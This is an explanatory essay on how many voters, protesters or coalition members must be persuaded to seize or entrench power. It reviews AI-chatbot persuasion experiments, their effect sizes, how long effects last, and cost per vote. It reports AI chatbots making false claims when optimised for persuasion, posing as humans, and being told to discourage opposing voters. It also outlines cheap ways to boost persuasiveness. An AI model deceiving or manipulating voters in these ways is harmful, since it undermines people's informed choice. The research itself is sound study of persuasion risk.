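# How many people must be persuaded for a seizure or entrenchment of power

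## What has to be counted: votes, participants and coalition members

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think, how they vote or what they do through messages, arguments and conversation. Campaigns, governments, charities and pressure groups all practise it, and social scientists have measured it for decades, mostly by experiment. In many recent experiments, a volunteer chats for some minutes with an AI chatbot that argues for a policy or a candidate, and researchers record how far the volunteer's opinion moves.

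Such an experiment nearly always yields an average, for instance a shift of four points on a scale from 0 to 100. But gaining or keeping power depends on how many people act. A candidate takes office with one more vote than the runner-up, a constitution changes when, say, two thirds of a parliament agree, and a president resigns when enough people protest or the generals stop taking orders. Finding out whether persuasion could put a person in power, or keep them there, therefore requires converting the average into a count. The two are less closely related than they seem, because a tiny average shift is sometimes enough to change the outcome and a large one can leave the count unchanged.

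### Taking power and keeping it

A seizure of power occurs when a person or group takes control that it did not have before, either over a government or over powers that belong to someone else. The clearest cases are illegal, as the phrase usually suggests, but a leader who intends never to leave office can also enter it by winning an election, so the lawful route has to be counted too.

The coup is the most studied of the unlawful routes. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets them count cases like the Soviet coup of 1991 as failures, since its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only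 three days. The definition excludes popular uprisings, because ordinary people carry them out, and self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes powers that belong to other institutions, such as the parliament or the courts.

Entrenchment follows winning power. As the American law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015) write in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, "In politics, winning is only the first step." They describe entrenchment, in its most general sense, as making political change harder than it otherwise would be, or should be. Under the broader "would be" definition, a constitution that protects free speech is also an entrenchment, though hardly anybody objects to it. The narrower sense relevant to power is changing rules, courts, media or offices so that whoever now governs becomes hard to remove.

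A majority can entrench itself through the formal rules of elections, by redrawing districts in its own favour or restricting who may vote. It can also use laws that on their face have nothing to do with elections. Levinson and Sachs cite Wisconsin, where in 2011 a Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which generally support Democratic candidates, but exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. That law took an ordinary majority, but other changes, especially constitutional ones, take a supermajority, meaning a required share above one half. How much the winner can lock in then depends on how many seats it won at the last election.

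### Three kinds of decisive number

The number of votes is the most familiar of the decisive numbers. Millions of people vote, and in most democracies voting takes about an hour and carries no danger. The secret ballot also protects voters from neighbours who would disapprove of their choice.

Fewer people join mass protests than vote, and each participant gives up or risks more. A demonstrator loses at least a day's work, and under a violent regime may be fired, injured or killed. Researchers usually compare movements by peak participation, the largest number of people observed at a movement's events at one time, as a share of the national population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth's well-known figure of 3.5 percent is such a share. A protest by a few percent of the population is enormous by historical standards, even though a party with a few percent of the vote is considered minor.

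Coalition members are the people in particular posts whose support a ruler or would-be ruler cannot do without: commanders of the troops near the capital, ministers, police chiefs, and the officials who pay the salaries. There may be only a few dozen of them. They take grave risks, since an officer who joins a failed coup can expect prison or worse. Political scientists call the set of people whose support keeps a ruler in office the winning coalition, and the wider pool from which its members could come the selectorate. *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a state, notes that even dictators today rely on other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants.

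A case from Powell and Thyne shows that the general public may matter little to this last number. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

The three numbers are connected. When huge crowds protested in Thailand in 2008, the army's General Anupong bluntly advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne do not class this as a coup, since advice is legal. But the crowd put pressure on the prime minister partly through a man who commanded troops, and much successful protest probably works this way, by changing what a few people in uniform are prepared to do.

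### What a persuasion effect is

Suppose 2,000 people in a study each rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the president should be allowed a third term. Half of them, chosen at random, then chat for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the third term, while the other half chat with a bot about gardening. Everyone then rates their agreement again.

If both groups start at an average of 40, and the first group ends at 47 and the gardeners at 42, the persuasion effect is five points, the difference between the two groups at the end. The first group's seven-point rise overstates the effect, because the gardeners rose two points without hearing any argument. Something in that week's news may have moved them, or answering the same question twice may have made them think again. Whatever the cause, it presumably moved the first group as well. People were assigned to the groups at random,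 so the conversation is the only systematic difference that could explain the remaining five points.

Real studies follow this plan closely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines its effect as the difference in average post-conversation opinion between people the AI tried to persuade and people it did not. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured each person's attitude as the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, and had the comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

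Researchers usually report the result in percentage points, which are easy to misread. A five-point change on a rating scale is a change in average feeling and does not mean that five people in a hundred changed sides.

To see why, suppose ten voters will each vote for a candidate if they rate her above 50 and against her if they rate her below 50. Here are three ways their average rating can rise by exactly four points.

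| | Ratings before | Ratings after | Shift in average | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convert | all ten at 30 | one at 70, nine at 30 | +4 | 1 |
| Ten warmer opponents | all ten at 30 | all ten at 34 | +4 | 0 |
| Ten waverers | all ten at 48 | all ten at 52 | +4 | 10 |

The average effect is the same in every row. In the first row, the candidate gains one vote because one person switches completely to her side. In the second, ten opponents dislike her slightly less, but all ten still vote against her. In the last, equally small shifts win her the whole group because everyone started close to switching. The number of votes gained therefore depends on where people start as well as how far they move, and an average effect contains no information about where they start.

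In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss presidential candidates with a chatbot. A referee pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* (2025) that someone who slides from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed 50. Hackenburg and colleagues report their average alongside a count of people who opposed a policy before the conversation and supported it afterwards. Such a count also depends on how it treats people who start at the midpoint. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, gives its main figure only for people who began above the midpoint, because someone at exactly 50 has to move only one point to be recorded as having crossed.

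An effect in points can be read directly as a number of people only when the researcher records a yes or a no, such as whether a person signed or voted for the party. The group's average is then the share who did it, so an effect of five points means five more people in every hundred. This is a net figure, so it could result from seven people being won over and two driven away.

The effect of a message also depends on how many people it could win over. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, consider the audience of a news outlet that favours one party. Setting aside anyone the outlet repels, they divide this audience into people who would vote for the party anyway, people who never will, and people who vote for it only because of the outlet. If, to use invented numbers, these groups are 60, 30 and 10 of every 100 people, the outlet raises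 the party's vote by ten points, but it has persuaded a quarter of the 40 who would not otherwise have voted for the party. A campaign would want to know whether a small effect came from a weak message or from an audience that mostly agreed already, since either can produce one.

### A changed opinion, a changed vote, a changed act

People often run these outcomes together, and a good deal of loose talk about persuasion and power comes from doing so.

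A changed opinion is any movement in what a person thinks or feels, and it is the easiest change to produce and measure. For a vote to change, the opinion has to shift enough to alter the person's choice, it has to be one the person votes on, and the person has to turn up. Someone may come round to the third term in the example above and still vote against the president because of taxes. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on research of this kind, similarly distinguishes views on specific, little-discussed policies, which are likely to be more flexible, from vote choice or party loyalty, which often resist change. Researchers can rarely see a changed vote directly because the ballot is secret, so they mostly rely on what people say they will do.

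A changed act is something a person does that takes money, effort or risk, like donating, joining a march or refusing an order. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and acts because research in other fields had shown that the two do not always change together. To count as having signed a petition, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and an email address, and agree to hear from the organisation. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they would sign, but as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, signing still demands fairly little. A person risks far more by spending a night in a square facing riot police, and evidence about petitions doesn't by itself show that people can be persuaded to do that.

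The decisive number counts a different kind of change in each case. Elections require changed votes, while protests and coups require people to act differently, with soldiers risking the most. Changing someone's opinion is at most a step toward changing their vote or actions.

### Switchers and mobilised voters

One person can change the margin in an election by one or two votes. As Hill, Hopkins and Huber (2021) explain in *Not by turnout alone*, a switcher, who moves from one side to the other, changes the margin by two because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. A mobilised voter, a supporter who votes instead of staying home, changes it by one.

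If a town's mayor leads a challenger by 510 votes to 490, the challenger can win 501 to 499 by persuading 11 of the mayor's voters to switch. Without switchers, the challenger needs votes from 21 people who would otherwise have stayed home, which makes the result 511 to 510. Persuading one of the mayor's voters to stay home also narrows the gap by one vote, so discouraging the other side's voters can be as effective as mobilizing one's own.

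A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as a supporter who is persuaded to turn out, but switchers may be more than twice as hard to find. Hill and colleagues observe that politicians who think turnout decides elections tend to please their core supporters, while those who think changed minds decide them court the undecided. A protest organiser can likewise try to convince doubters or get people who already agree to attend, but only those who attend add to the crowd.

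### How many must be reached

If a message has an effect of a given number of points, how many people must it reach for the persuader to gain or keep power, and can it reach that many?

Suppose a candidate trails by 100,000 votes and needs 50,001 voters to switch. If a conversation with a chatbot persuades a net two voters in every hundred to switch, about 2.5 million voters must have that conversation. If half the effect wears off before election day, the number rises to five million, which is more than a state with four million voters has. With a deficit of 1,000 votes and the same rates of persuasion and fading, the candidate has to reach about 50,000 people, which a well-funded campaign might manage. Whether persuasion can close the gap therefore depends on exposure, the share of the target group that receives the message and attends to it, and on retention, the share of the immediate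 effect that remains at the later date.

A coup plotter, by contrast, can easily reach twenty officers by telephone. The difficulty is getting particular officers to agree, at the risk of their lives, without any of the others reporting the call.

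## How much AI conversations and political advertisements change minds

The example above uses an invented figure of two switchers in every hundred conversations. Real experiments have measured effects ranging from none to shifts of more than ten points. Much of the spread comes from differences in how much people already knew about the subject and how long the researchers waited before asking them again.

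### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which chatbots and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or a leading AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to. The fourth experiment was about donations to charity.

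The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champion debaters. The researchers let the debaters choose the proposals they expected to argue best, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 similar conversations.

| Persuader | Persuasion effect, in points on a 0 to 100 scale |
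|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 survey workers, the best of 1,154 in a tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. They could also see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Their messages became longer and contained more facts, but the debaters were only about a point more persuasive than before, which could be chance. Because averages might hide a few unusually persuasive people, the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader separately. None of the 318 estimates was above the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9.

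Among people who opposed a proposal beforehand, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. Some of the 48 percent would have switched even after an unrelated conversation, because they started near the midpoint or answered carelessly the first time. The 16.5-point gap between the AI and the humans is a safer number, since such switching should affect both sides equally. The debaters had also picked proposals that suited persuasion, and the researchers measured support right after the conversation.

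### Facts in bulk, and what they cost in accuracy

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. To test whether speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the chatbots wait as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

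The researchers attribute this to the number of fact-checkable claims, meaning statements of fact that somebody could look up. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in average effect across the groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in effect between human and AI persuaders.

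This evidence is good but not conclusive. Slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages, so the experiment never varied the number of claims alone. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who made between four and five, but it did no better than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why claims work. Each claim may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

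An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, supports the same conclusion. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues, and compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective, and some of these strategies did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the tactic people feared from the consultancy Cambridge Analytica after 2016, added less than half a point.

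Later training could matter more than a model's size. A model trained with ten times the computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also tested a cheap method in which a second model scores at least a dozen draft replies at every turn and the chatbot sends the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without owning a leading AI company or getting permission from one. With every method combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

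The combination made the chatbots less truthful. Across all the experiments, fact-checkers rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate, but in the most persuasive combinations about 30 percent of claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent accurate when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The false claims seem to be a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion, because a model instructed to make things up made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Voters are unlikely to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of false claims and listeners' sense that their partner had invented things.

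Whether a conversation persuades more than a written message is less settled. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a chat had 41 to 52 percent more effect than a 200-word message by the same model. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The chat's advantage in the first study was only three or four points, which a smaller experiment like the second can easily miss, so the first study probably deserves more weight.

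### Voters and candidates

Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates, rather than policy proposals, before three national elections. The participants were 2,306 people in the United States in 2024, and 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland in 2025. Each talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The experiments had no neutral chat, so the measured effect is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's bot and people who talked to the rival's. That gap combines the effects of both bots, so if they were equally persuasive, the effect of one bot compared with no conversation would be roughly half as large.

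The main outcome was a rating from 0 (complete preference for one candidate) to 100 (complete preference for the other). In the United States, the gap between people who had talked to the Harris bot and people who had talked to the Trump bot was 2.9 points. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points in Poland, where they were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

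Lin and colleagues separately asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Among Americans, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris bot than after talking to the pro-Trump bot, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump bot. In Canada, the equivalent differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. In Poland, they were 9.5 points for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki in the first round, and 11.4 and 13.3 when people were asked about a run-off between the two.

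The Americans' answers can also be compared with what they said before the chat. By that measure, Harris's bot gained her 2.1 voters in every hundred, and Trump's gained him 1.4. The invented figure of two in a hundred is therefore about right for a single conversation about a US presidential candidate, at least for a few minutes afterwards. Some of these people had been undecided or backed neither candidate, so winning them over shifted the margin by one vote each, rather than the two votes gained from a switcher.

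The chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own side to vote and to discourage the other. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting, again on a scale of 0 to 100, was about two points higher after talking to their own candidate's bot than after talking to the rival's, though at least half of them had already rated themselves at 100. The attempts to discourage voting had no detectable effect on Americans of either party. On this evidence, an AI conversation can win over a few opponents and firm up a few supporters, but there is no sign that it keeps opponents from voting.

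Here too, the bots were less persuasive when told to avoid facts and evidence. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, this instruction shrank the gap in candidate ratings by more than half in Canada and by about three quarters in Poland. One referee, in the correspondence headed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), objected that the instruction also forbade critical thinking and reasoned argument, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop. Forbidding personal tailoring, which the researchers tried only in Poland, made no significant difference.

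### What is left after a month, and after most of a year

A campaign needs opinions to stay changed until people act on them. After one month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained, according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

For the US election, Lin and colleagues contacted their participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate rating remained. They based this estimate on whether people who moved during the chat still held their new position. A plain comparison between the two groups gave about a quarter, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In stated votes, support for Harris was still about three points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot, but the effect on support for Trump had disappeared. "About a third" is a fair summary for the rating,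 but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the immediate effects.

The longest follow-up came in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed British policies with a human or an AI five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI therefore retained about 14 percent of its effect and the humans about 5 percent.

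These numbers suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 40 percent survived each month, only 1 percent would be left after five months (0.4^5). The measured remainder is far larger, so a minority of the change seems to last. This comparison is rough, since the studies used different models and issues. None of them measured the effect in the first few weeks, which matters because a campaign would presumably hold most of its conversations shortly before the vote. It is also unknown whether further conversations would restore the effect or add to it. A chatbot could hold ten conversations with the same voter far more cheaply than a canvasser could.

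### Campaign contact and advertising before chatbots

Older evidence suggested that elections are hard to win by persuasion. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which real campaigns contacted American voters, for example by canvassing, telephone or post. Its best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. One exception was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact also had an effect when campaigns made it long before election day and measured the result immediately, but that effect decayed.

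Advertisements did slightly better, at least in surveys. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to some 34,000 people in 59 experiments. An advertisement moved the candidate's favourability by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, and its effect on the intended vote was too small to distinguish from zero. The results were much the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground and other states.

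Both studies predate persuasive chatbots, so they cannot settle how much a chatbot would change minds. They remain the standard of comparison, though, and the American results for AI look less dramatic beside them. A shift of 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100, and half of the 2.9-point gap between the Harris bot and the Trump bot is about one and a half points. The comparison is rough because the scales measure slightly different things, but Lin and colleagues conceded to their referees that the effects they observed, particularly in the US election, were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements. AI had larger effects than the older studies found on policy questions and in the Canadian and Polish elections.

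An experiment in a real campaign would be more informative than another survey. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, but none of the AI experiments described here measured whether or how participants actually voted. Lin and colleagues took care not to affect the election result, and told participants the experiment's purpose before election day.

### Why a presidential choice moves less than a view on a little-known policy

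The most likely reason is that people have already heard so much about presidential candidates. If an opinion is the average of everything a person has heard about a subject, new information changes it less when she has already heard a lot. Suppose a voter has heard 190 things about a candidate, averaging 30 on a favourability scale of 0 to 100. Hearing ten more that each deserve a 70 raises her opinion to 32. If she had heard only ten things about a policy, also averaging 30, ten new ones rated 70 would raise her opinion to 50. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* draws the same logic from earlier research, which found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

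An experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure fits this account. Voters had to decide whether to legalise certain psychedelic drugs, a question most of them had probably spent little time on. Lin and colleagues ran the experiment with 501 people. Among those without an extreme view, people who talked to a bot in favour ended up 22.7 points more favourable to the measure than people who talked to a bot against it. Even strong opponents moved almost 15 points toward yes, relative to a comparison group.

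The importance of an election cannot fully explain the difference, because Canadians and Poles were also choosing who would govern them and they moved three times as far as Americans. Lin and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains this too. Donald Trump had been in the news almost constantly for nine years, while Carney had entered electoral politics only months before the Canadian vote. That is plausible but untested, and the countries also differ in other ways, such as how many parties compete and how loyal voters are to them. Party loyalty probably matters separately from information, since a voter may accept new facts about a candidate and still not want the other party to win.

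The best-known contests are therefore the hardest for someone seeking power to sway by argument. A referendum on an obscure constitutional change may be much easier.

### What paid volunteers can and cannot show

The participants in all these AI experiments were people who sign up for paid online surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour. This doesn't invalidate comparisons within an experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a debater.

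The evidence also does not suggest that the volunteers were an odd sample of the public. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reweighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. Earlier research has also found that messages which work well on paid survey workers tend to work well on representative samples, which supports the ranking of methods more than the size of any effect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect still visible after five to ten months is hard to explain by participants just saying what the researchers want to hear.

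The serious problem is that the researchers paid for participants' attention. Someone paid to finish a survey will read 294-word replies for a quarter of an hour, but a voter at home can close the window. People who agree to talk to a chatbot may also be easier to convince. Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more and smaller ones among people heavily involved in politics. They also observed that a campaign's hardest task would be getting the other side's supporters, who moved most, to start a conversation. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics, as Nature Asia (2025) noted in announcing the study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who have estimated what persuasion by chatbot would cost per vote, also emphasize the difficulty of getting people to listen.

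These studies also rely mostly on what people say. In separate work on petitions and donations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation's effect on people's opinions was a poor predictor of its effect on their actions.

The immediate effects therefore probably overstate how much a stranger's chatbot would persuade an ordinary voter, and they leave out the people who never reply. But all the persuaders were strangers, and a message from a friend can be unusually effective, so an assistant that someone has used and trusted for years might be more persuasive than a bot met once in a survey.

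| Message | Effect | Outcome measured | Time since the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.9 points | Agreement, 0 to 100 | Minutes |
| The same | 1.9 points | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 5 to 10 months |
| Human conversation on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues | 7.3 points | Agreement, 0 to 100 | Minutes |
| The same | 0.4 points (could be zero) | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 5 to 10 months |
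| Harris bot against Trump bot, Lin and colleagues | 2.9 points | Candidate rating, 0 to 100 | Minutes |
| The same | 3.1 (Harris) and 2.2 (Trump) in every hundred people | Stated vote | Minutes |
| The same | About a third of the first change | Candidate rating, 0 to 100 | Over a month |
| Rival bots in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues | 10.0 and 9.9 points | Candidate rating, 0 to 100 | Minutes |
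| One campaign advertisement, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck | 0.05 points | Favourability, 1 to 5 | Minutes |
| Campaign contact in US general elections, Kalla and Broockman | About zero | Vote choice | Up to election day |

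## From an experimental effect to people persuaded in a real campaign

Unlike a researcher with paid volunteers, a campaign has to find its own audience, and it needs those people to stay persuaded until they vote. The number it ends up with is roughly

people persuaded = target group × exposure × effect on those exposed × retention − people the other side wins back

Suppose a candidate for governor has the mobile numbers of her target group, a million voters who are not firmly committed to anyone. She texts all of them, and 100,000 reply and talk to her chatbot for a few minutes, so exposure is 10 percent. If the bot wins over a net two in every hundred, as the pro-Harris bot did in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, she gains 2,000 voters. The conversations take place a month before the election, and if a third of the effect lasts until then, she keeps about 670. Her opponent's chatbot,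 which is just as persuasive, talks to 60,000 of the same million people and wins back 400 voters after the same decline. She ends up with a net gain of about 270 voters.

The first four terms multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the 670. How much a campaign can gain from each term therefore depends on how much that term can change. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, the effects of different persuaders, from ordinary survey workers to the best AI, differed by less than a factor of three. Exposure can range from almost nobody to almost everybody.

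The effect also has to be measured on the same kind of people it is applied to. If the candidate texts only undecided voters, each conversation may well gain her more than the experimental average, but she can't apply that larger effect to the whole electorate.

### A price for each persuaded person

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did most of this calculation with real prices, starting from two survey experiments in the United States.

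The first experiment, in December 2024, had 5,198 participants and was about whether illegal immigrants should pay the reduced tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supports the idea, others discussed it with a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support for the policy by 15.5 percentage points and the teacher's video by 15.7. Five weeks later, a little under half of each effect remained (6.9 and 7.0 points). In some conversations the chatbot posed as a human, which made no difference to its effect.

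The second experiment, in March 2025, had 5,267 participants and used a newer model and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot did somewhat better than the advertisement in arguing against a higher minimum wage (12.5 points against 9.7) and worse in arguing that transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as (6.0 against 9.8). Across these two issues and immigration, the chatbot and the advertisements won over practically the same share of people.

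Chen and colleagues told the chatbot to keep each reply to at most 60 words. This limit may explain part of the tie, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its lead over debaters when it had to write short, slow messages. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), newer and wordier models beat a campaign video on the same immigration policy, by 20.3 points to 13.5.

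The 2025 study then estimated what each method would cost per "vote", which Chen and colleagues use to mean one more person who supports the tuition policy about five weeks after the message. They did not ask anyone to choose a candidate. They put the five-week effect at 5 points, which is closer to the average over their three immigration questions than to the 6.9 points for tuition. The lower figure raises the estimated cost of both methods by the same proportion, so it does not affect the comparison.

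Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would be a YouTube video that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners told them that a thousand showings had cost about $50 during the 2024 election. People in the survey had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so Chen and colleagues assumed that it would move ordinary viewers only 1 percent as much. That is one persuaded viewer in 2,000, at a cost of about $100.

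To find people willing to talk to the chatbot, they ran advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook, first with only an invitation and then with an offer of a $1 gift card. They also worked out what it would cost to hire people on Prolific, the paid survey panel they had used for the experiments.

| Method | One viewing or conversation | Cost per "vote" | "Votes" available |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000, from 42 million viewers in a month |
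| Chatbot, Meta invitation | $3.68 | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000, from showing it to 130 million adults |
| Chatbot, Prolific panel | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500, from all 110,000 US members |

The chatbot looks cheaper in every row, but few of the people invited talked to it. The first invitation reached 14,523 accounts, and 55 people typed something to the bot. The paid invitation reached 8,253 accounts, and 73 people typed at least two messages. In 59 percent of the conversations that came from the paid invitation, the person typed nothing.

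The 57,000 comes from applying the second rate to half the adults in the United States. About 1.1 million of them would hold a conversation and 5 percent of those would be persuaded, which is roughly 0.04 percent of the people invited. At the same prices this would cost about $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily raise, so the number of people willing to talk would limit the operation long before money did. The 57,000 would also be scattered across the country, and only a fraction would live anywhere with a close race.

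### The 1 percent assumption

Whether the chatbot really is cheaper depends almost entirely on the 1 percent figure. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a video's hypothetical 16-point effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign one day after viewing. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14. Chen and colleagues used the lowest because real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Both reasons are true. But a low guess is cautious only as an estimate of what advertisements can do, and it makes the chatbot look better when the two are compared.

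On their figures, a vote won by advertising costs one dollar divided by the share of the survey effect that survives in real life. That is $100 if 1 percent survives, about $7 if 14 percent does, and less than $2 if 60 percent does. The chatbot, at $48 to $74 per vote, is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2 percent of their survey effect. At the experts' median, the month of YouTube advertising would yield about 290,000 votes, compared with the 21,000 that Chen and colleagues estimated.

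The assumed price of advertising may also be too high. Google's data put a thousand showings at $2.70 to $8.10, and even the upper figure lowers the cost per vote to about $16 with the 1 percent assumption unchanged. But practitioners had just paid election-season prices, so their figure is probably more reliable than a general price list, and $50 is reasonable for the last weeks before a vote. A campaign that starts early might pay much less.

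Chen and colleagues applied no discount to the chatbot, and they acknowledge that this could overstate its effect. When they compared transcripts, they found that volunteers on Prolific were more persuadable or readier to engage than people recruited through Meta. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that people who know they are in a scientific study may see the AI as more neutral than a campaign's bot.

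If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its survey effect, it would cost $340 to $530 per vote. That discount is probably too large, because much of the discount on advertisements is for viewers who look away, and someone who types a reply is at least reading. But some discount is due, because the cost estimate includes any Meta conversation in which the person typed at least one message, whereas the typical survey participant typed four. Any discount raises the chatbot's cost per vote.

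The cost per person persuaded also rises if only changes in vote choice count. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, about two Americans in a hundred moved to the bot's presidential candidate. If a third of them stay there, the lasting gain is 0.7 in a hundred, compared with the 5 in a hundred that Chen and colleagues assumed for tuition. Conversations at $2.39 to $3.68 each would then cost between $340 and $530 per vote, before any discount. There is no equivalent figure for advertisements, because the effect on vote choice that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured was too small to distinguish from zero.

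### How many people will talk to a campaign's bot

Few people who saw Chen and colleagues' invitation accepted it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that an ordinary message that spreads widely will usually persuade more people than a very persuasive one with ordinary reach. This is because successful digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

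This correctly describes what varies, but persuasiveness still matters to a campaign. It cannot decide that its video will spread, and once it has bought all the reach it can, a message twice as persuasive persuades twice as many people.

American campaigns in 2026 offer the first rough idea of exposure outside a study. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of them used AI to hold text conversations with voters before the November midterm elections, in some cases to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a human nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

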